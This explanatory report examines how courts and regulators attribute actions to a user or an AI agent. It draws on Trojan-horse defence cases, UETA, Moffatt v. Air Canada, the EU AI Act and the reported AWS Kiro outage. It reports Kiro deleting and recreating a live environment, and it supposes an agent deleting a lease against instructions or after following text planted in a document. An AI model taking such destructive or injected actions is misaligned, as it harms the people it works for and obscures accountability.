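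The verdict shows that an undisputed record may not settle who was responsible. Everyone agreed on which computer the attack came from, but the jury still had to decide who was controlling it. The verdict doesn't establish that a Trojan existed, because English juries give no reasons and these jurors had to acquit if they were less than sure that Caffrey had launched the attack.

Other defendants had better evidence. SCL describes how prosecutors dropped charges against Julian Green over 172 indecent images of children after experts found 11 Trojans on his computer. In Karl Schofield's case, prosecutors accepted expert evidence that a Trojan had put 14 such images on the PC. Defendants have also used the defence in disputes about ordinary office documents. CERIAS's *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases* mentions Pitts, an American accountant charged with tax evasion. Pitts blamed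 a virus that had altered the accountant's own documents but none of the clients', and was acquitted.

### Testing the excuse in R v F

Examiners seldom publish how they investigated such a claim. In *R v F (2025)*, Junade Ali (2025) describes an investigation he carried out as the expert witness. The defendant, charged with offences involving child sexual abuse images, said that someone had hacked his two phones. Ali first considered whether this was plausible. The phones ran different operating systems, both recently updated, so an attacker would have needed previously unknown flaws of a kind that sell for millions of dollars.

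Ali then searched copies of the phones' storage for signs of a break-in. The only matches came from web pages the defendant had visited while reading about cybersecurity and monitoring tools. So much material had arrived because the defendant had asked to join a group on Telegram, a messaging app, and the app automatically saved what other members posted.

Ali concluded that the defendant had intentionally copied some of the material, but that Telegram had downloaded the vast majority without his intending it. When the jury asked what this meant for the verdict, the judge told them they had to be sure the defendant had intended to download at least one item in each category. They convicted him on every count less than an hour later. By then he had abandoned the hacking claim and was blaming friends who, he said, had used his phones.

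Software the defendant had chosen to use performed most of the downloads, so a list of files and times could not have settled the case by itself. The automation did not excuse him, though, because the jury was sure he had intended part of the downloading. A criminal court would have to separate what a user intended from the rest of an agent's work in much the same way.

### What is harder when the AI did it

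An examiner who looks for malware is looking for something that shouldn't be there. On Ana's laptop, the agent is supposed to be there.

| What the examiner checks | Malware | Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the software is present | Finding it supports the defence | Finding it proves little, because Ana installed it |
| Whether it could have done the act | Depends on what the malware can do | Usually yes, because Ana gave it access to the folder |
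| Whether the user allowed it to run | No | Yes |
| Whether it kept a record | Rarely, and it may delete itself | Often, in a transcript of requests and commands |
| What remains in dispute | Whether the malware acted | Whether the agent acted, and whether Ana had asked it to |

The excuse is therefore plausible from the start. Security Risk Advisors worry that an agent could become a "get out of jail free card" for a user who has deleted a database or sent an abusive email. Finding the Trojans practically ended the prosecution in Green's case, but investigators who find an agent on Ana's laptop must still determine whether it did the damage, since she probably used it that day for something harmless.

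The examiner is in one respect better off than the examiners in Caffrey's case. If the transcript contains no deletion, and the chain of processes leads from the deletion to a PowerShell window that Ana opened herself, her excuse looks very weak. If the deletion came from a click in File Explorer, the evidence may never show whether Ana or the agent made it. Prompt injection also revives Caffrey's defence in a new form, because an outsider really may have caused the deletion through a program that Ana was entitled to run.

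Unlike a true Trojan defence, which normally clears the defendant, "the AI did it" may be true without clearing Ana. If she told the agent to delete the lease, she intended the result as much as if she had deleted it herself. If the agent misread her request, she probably lacked the intent that a serious criminal charge would require. But a civil claim can rest on carelessness, and giving an agent permission to delete the only signed copy of a lease might be careless.

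### Electronic agents in American contract law

Contract lawyers dealt with a simpler version of this problem in 1999, when they drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law for American states. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

Under West Virginia's version of Section 9, *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature*, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. In their official commentary, the drafters treat an "electronic agent" as a tool and its acts as those of the person using it. One of their examples is a computer that sends a purchase order when stock runs low. They wanted to ensure that the order would be attributed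 to the business operating the computer, not to the machine.

Section 14 covers contracts that software makes. Under the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If Ana's agent accepts a new lease online for her employer, the employer can't get out of the lease merely because nobody read it.

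A separate agent account is meant to show a security team whether Ana or agent01 clicked Accept. Under UETA, that distinction may hardly matter to the landlord, because either click is attributable to the employer if it was using the agent for its business. The log still helps the employer work out what went wrong and helps the landlord prove that the click came from the employer's agent and not from an impostor.

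The Act doesn't settle Flanagan's question of who is responsible when an agent buys something its user specifically told it not to buy. Under Section 9, the effect of an attributed record depends on the surrounding circumstances and any agreement between the parties, so a court would have to look at what the seller knew and what the user had agreed to. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming, but they foresaw that later software might act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

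UETA also applies only to transactions between two or more people or organisations. Deleting a file on a laptop is a one-sided act, so UETA does not cover the loss of the lease.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A small Canadian case is closer to the employer's position. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, excluded claims made after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

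In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

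Nobody disputed that the chatbot, not an employee, had given the answer, but that didn't help Air Canada. Ana's employer could expect a similar response if it told its client that the agent, not the company, had deleted the lease. However, Moffatt's claim concerned a misleading statement to a customer rather than a deleted file, and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision. The decision also doesn't help determine how to divide a loss between an employer and an employee, or between a company and the maker of its software.

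A simple record that the other side doesn't contest can be more useful than an elaborate but disputed one. In this case, Moffatt supplied a screenshot of the conversation, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal can accept evidence that an ordinary court would exclude, but the airline had in any case admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading.

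Air Canada lost two further points because it failed to produce documents. It relied on contract terms without supplying them, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference (an assumption that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline) and accepted Moffatt's figure.

A company that keeps agent transcripts and then fails to produce them could face the same inference. But a company that never turned on file auditing has nothing to withhold, although a client might call the omission careless. Sardianos and colleagues propose a signed list of recorded routes, which would help a tribunal tell these two companies apart.

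### Getting a log accepted as evidence

Courts have accepted computer records for decades and rarely exclude a log because it is electronic. The party relying on the log must still show that it is what they claim it is. In US federal courts, a qualified person can certify that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. A tamper-evident log makes this easier, but showing that nobody altered an entry doesn't prove that a particular person was at the keyboard.

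An inference from the log is more open to challenge than the log itself. Sardianos and colleagues note that US federal judges may consider a method's error rate, among other factors, when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An expert who says that powershell.exe deleted the lease can point to event 4663. But if the expert says that Claude probably edited the lease because the event scored 75, they would have to explain why nobody has published how often such scores are wrong.

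Ana also needs access to the evidence. Her employer holds the Windows log and the EDR data, and the agent's maker may hold the requests sent to the model. Sardianos and colleagues point out that defendants routinely can't inspect the proprietary systems that produce evidence against them. If her employer shows her only a score, she can't show that she was editing the same file as Claude.

### Logging duties in the EU and in American health care

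The logging duties in the EU's AI Act probably don't cover the agent on Ana's laptop. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the agent's maker holds the logs on its own servers, the employer could have little to keep.

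Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

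Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. Tidying a folder is not comparable. An ordinary office agent also does not seem to qualify as a safety component of a product, because the 2026 regulation excludes software intended only for functions such as user assistance, automation or convenience. The same regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that approved inspection bodies may assess, so an agent can be high-risk, but not merely because it is an agent.

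Whether the Act requires an agent to keep logs depends on the job it does. If Ana's employer used the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent could fall under the high-risk rules, and the employer might take on the maker's duties because it had changed the product's purpose. The high-risk list also includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate staff behaviour. An AI product that an employer buys to find out whether Ana or her agent is doing the work could therefore have to keep logs under the Act even when the agent does not.

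Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't require a log to name both a person and an agent. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and those logs must identify the people who checked the results.

In American health care, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is more specific about identity. It requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to assign each user a unique name or number so that they can track who uses electronic patient data. They must also have a way to record and examine activity in the systems that hold the data.

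The rule dates from 2003 and defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. It is unclear whether an agent counts as a separate user or as a tool of the nurse whose login it shares. A hospital could argue that it complies because the nurse's login is unique to her. But if her agent opens 300 patient files overnight, the hospital can't tell from the account name which files she read herself. A separate account for the agent, with a record of whom it serves, would fit the rule's purpose much better. The rule still wouldn't determine who has to compensate a patient.

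### Evidence from the agent's maker

An agent's maker often has the best evidence about why the agent acted, and no obvious reason to hand it over. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives some claimants a way to get that evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so an agent released earlier stays under the old rules. Courts may have to decide how that cutoff applies to an agent whose maker updates it every few days.

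Chambers explains that a claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. But a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. A legal commentary on Mondaq adds that in certain circumstances, such as when a case is too technically complex to prove in the ordinary way, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The court also presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose required evidence. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

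Suppose an agent on Ana's home computer deletes the only copies of her family photographs. She could ask the court to order the maker to disclose its records of her request and the model's responses. She would first have to make it plausible that the agent, and not Ana herself, deleted the photographs. A process record that leads back to agent.exe couldn't prove a defect, but it might be enough to meet that requirement and so give her access to better evidence.

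The Directive almost certainly doesn't cover the lease, whoever the client is. It covers damage to natural persons, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and Ana's employer is a company. It also covers lost data only if people don't use the data for professional purposes, and the lease was in a company's contracts folder. Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU withdrew a proposal for a separate law that would have made it easier for claimants to prove causation. The employer would have to rely on its contract with the maker and on national law.

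### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026, two parties publicly described the same incident but disagreed on whether a person or an AI agent was at fault. The Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

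Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
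| What happened | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | A short interruption to one service in one region |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent act without human intervention | A role with the wrong permissions |
| Evidence offered | Four unnamed people, and a senior employee's comments | The company's own statement |
| Second incident | AI tools were involved in another disruption | None at AWS; a spokesperson said it happened elsewhere in Amazon |

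The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper's sources described who deleted the environment, while Amazon described whose mistake made the deletion possible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Kiro could have done so after an engineer wrongly gave it the power to.

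The newspaper's original story had already included Amazon's defence that this was "user error, not AI error", according to GeekWire. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, but permissions alone don't explain why the agent deleted anything. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had an operator's level of access with no compulsory review by a second person. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the missing review was the main fault, at least part of the blame belongs to the company, not just to the engineer whose "user error" Amazon cited.

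Outsiders can't check either version. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Neither side published the agent's transcript, the commands it ran or the history of the role's permissions. Those records would have shown what the engineer asked for, whether anyone approved the deletion and who had set the permissions. In March, Amazon disputed another Financial Times report, about outages on its shopping site. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and again blamed user error.

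Amazon was in an unusual position because it both employs the engineers and sells the agent. A finding of user error protects its product. Usually the employer and the agent's maker are separate businesses, and each would have a reason to demand the other's records.

### Who answers for the client's lease

The same record has different consequences for Ana, her employer and the agent's maker. The table assumes she was doing her ordinary work with an agent her employer had approved. The details would vary by country and contract.

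| What the evidence supports | Ana | Her employer | The agent's maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana deleted the lease by hand | May face discipline | Probably answers to the client | Nothing to answer for |
| The agent deleted it on her clear instruction | Much the same as if she had done it by hand | Probably answers to the client | Probably nothing to answer for |
| The agent misread "tidy the folder" | Depends on whether her request and supervision were reasonable | Probably answers to the client | Perhaps, if the product fell short of its contract or was defective |
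| The agent followed text planted in a document | Little to answer for, unless she ignored warnings | Probably answers to the client | Perhaps, if it lacked reasonable protection |
| Nobody can tell whether Ana or the agent did it | The employer has weak grounds for blaming her | Probably answers to the client | The employer will struggle to prove a claim |

The employer's liability barely changes whether a person or an AI agent lost the lease. In common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for the carelessness of its staff at work, and software it uses in its business is not a legal person that could be liable instead. The client mainly needs to prove that the employer had the lease, had a duty to look after it and lost it. An empty folder may be better evidence of this than any audit log. If the employer has a backup, the client may have no claim.

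The record matters most to Ana. A Windows event under her name is consistent with every row of the table, so her employer shouldn't treat it as proof that she deleted the file. The transcript could help her if it shows she asked only for a tidy folder, or hurt her if it shows she told the agent to delete everything. If she clicked Allow on a list of files, her employer would also need to know what the box displayed. And if the company had approved the agent, given it full access to the contracts folder and kept no backup, she could fairly say that people senior to her made the main mistakes.

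To recover its loss from the maker, the employer has to prove more: that the agent deleted the lease, that the fault lay in the product and not in Ana's request, and that the contract allows the claim. Business software contracts commonly limit what the supplier has to pay. The maker would probably reply, as Amazon did about Kiro, that the customer set the permissions and that any tool or person with the same access could have done the same damage. The employer could answer with a transcript showing that Ana told the agent to delete nothing and that it deleted the lease anyway.

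That transcript may be gone before the dispute begins, since a client may not ask for a signed lease until the tenancy ends. An employer that learns the lease is lost while the transcript still exists should copy the transcript, the Windows events and the agent's permission settings before questioning anyone, and should give Ana a copy too.
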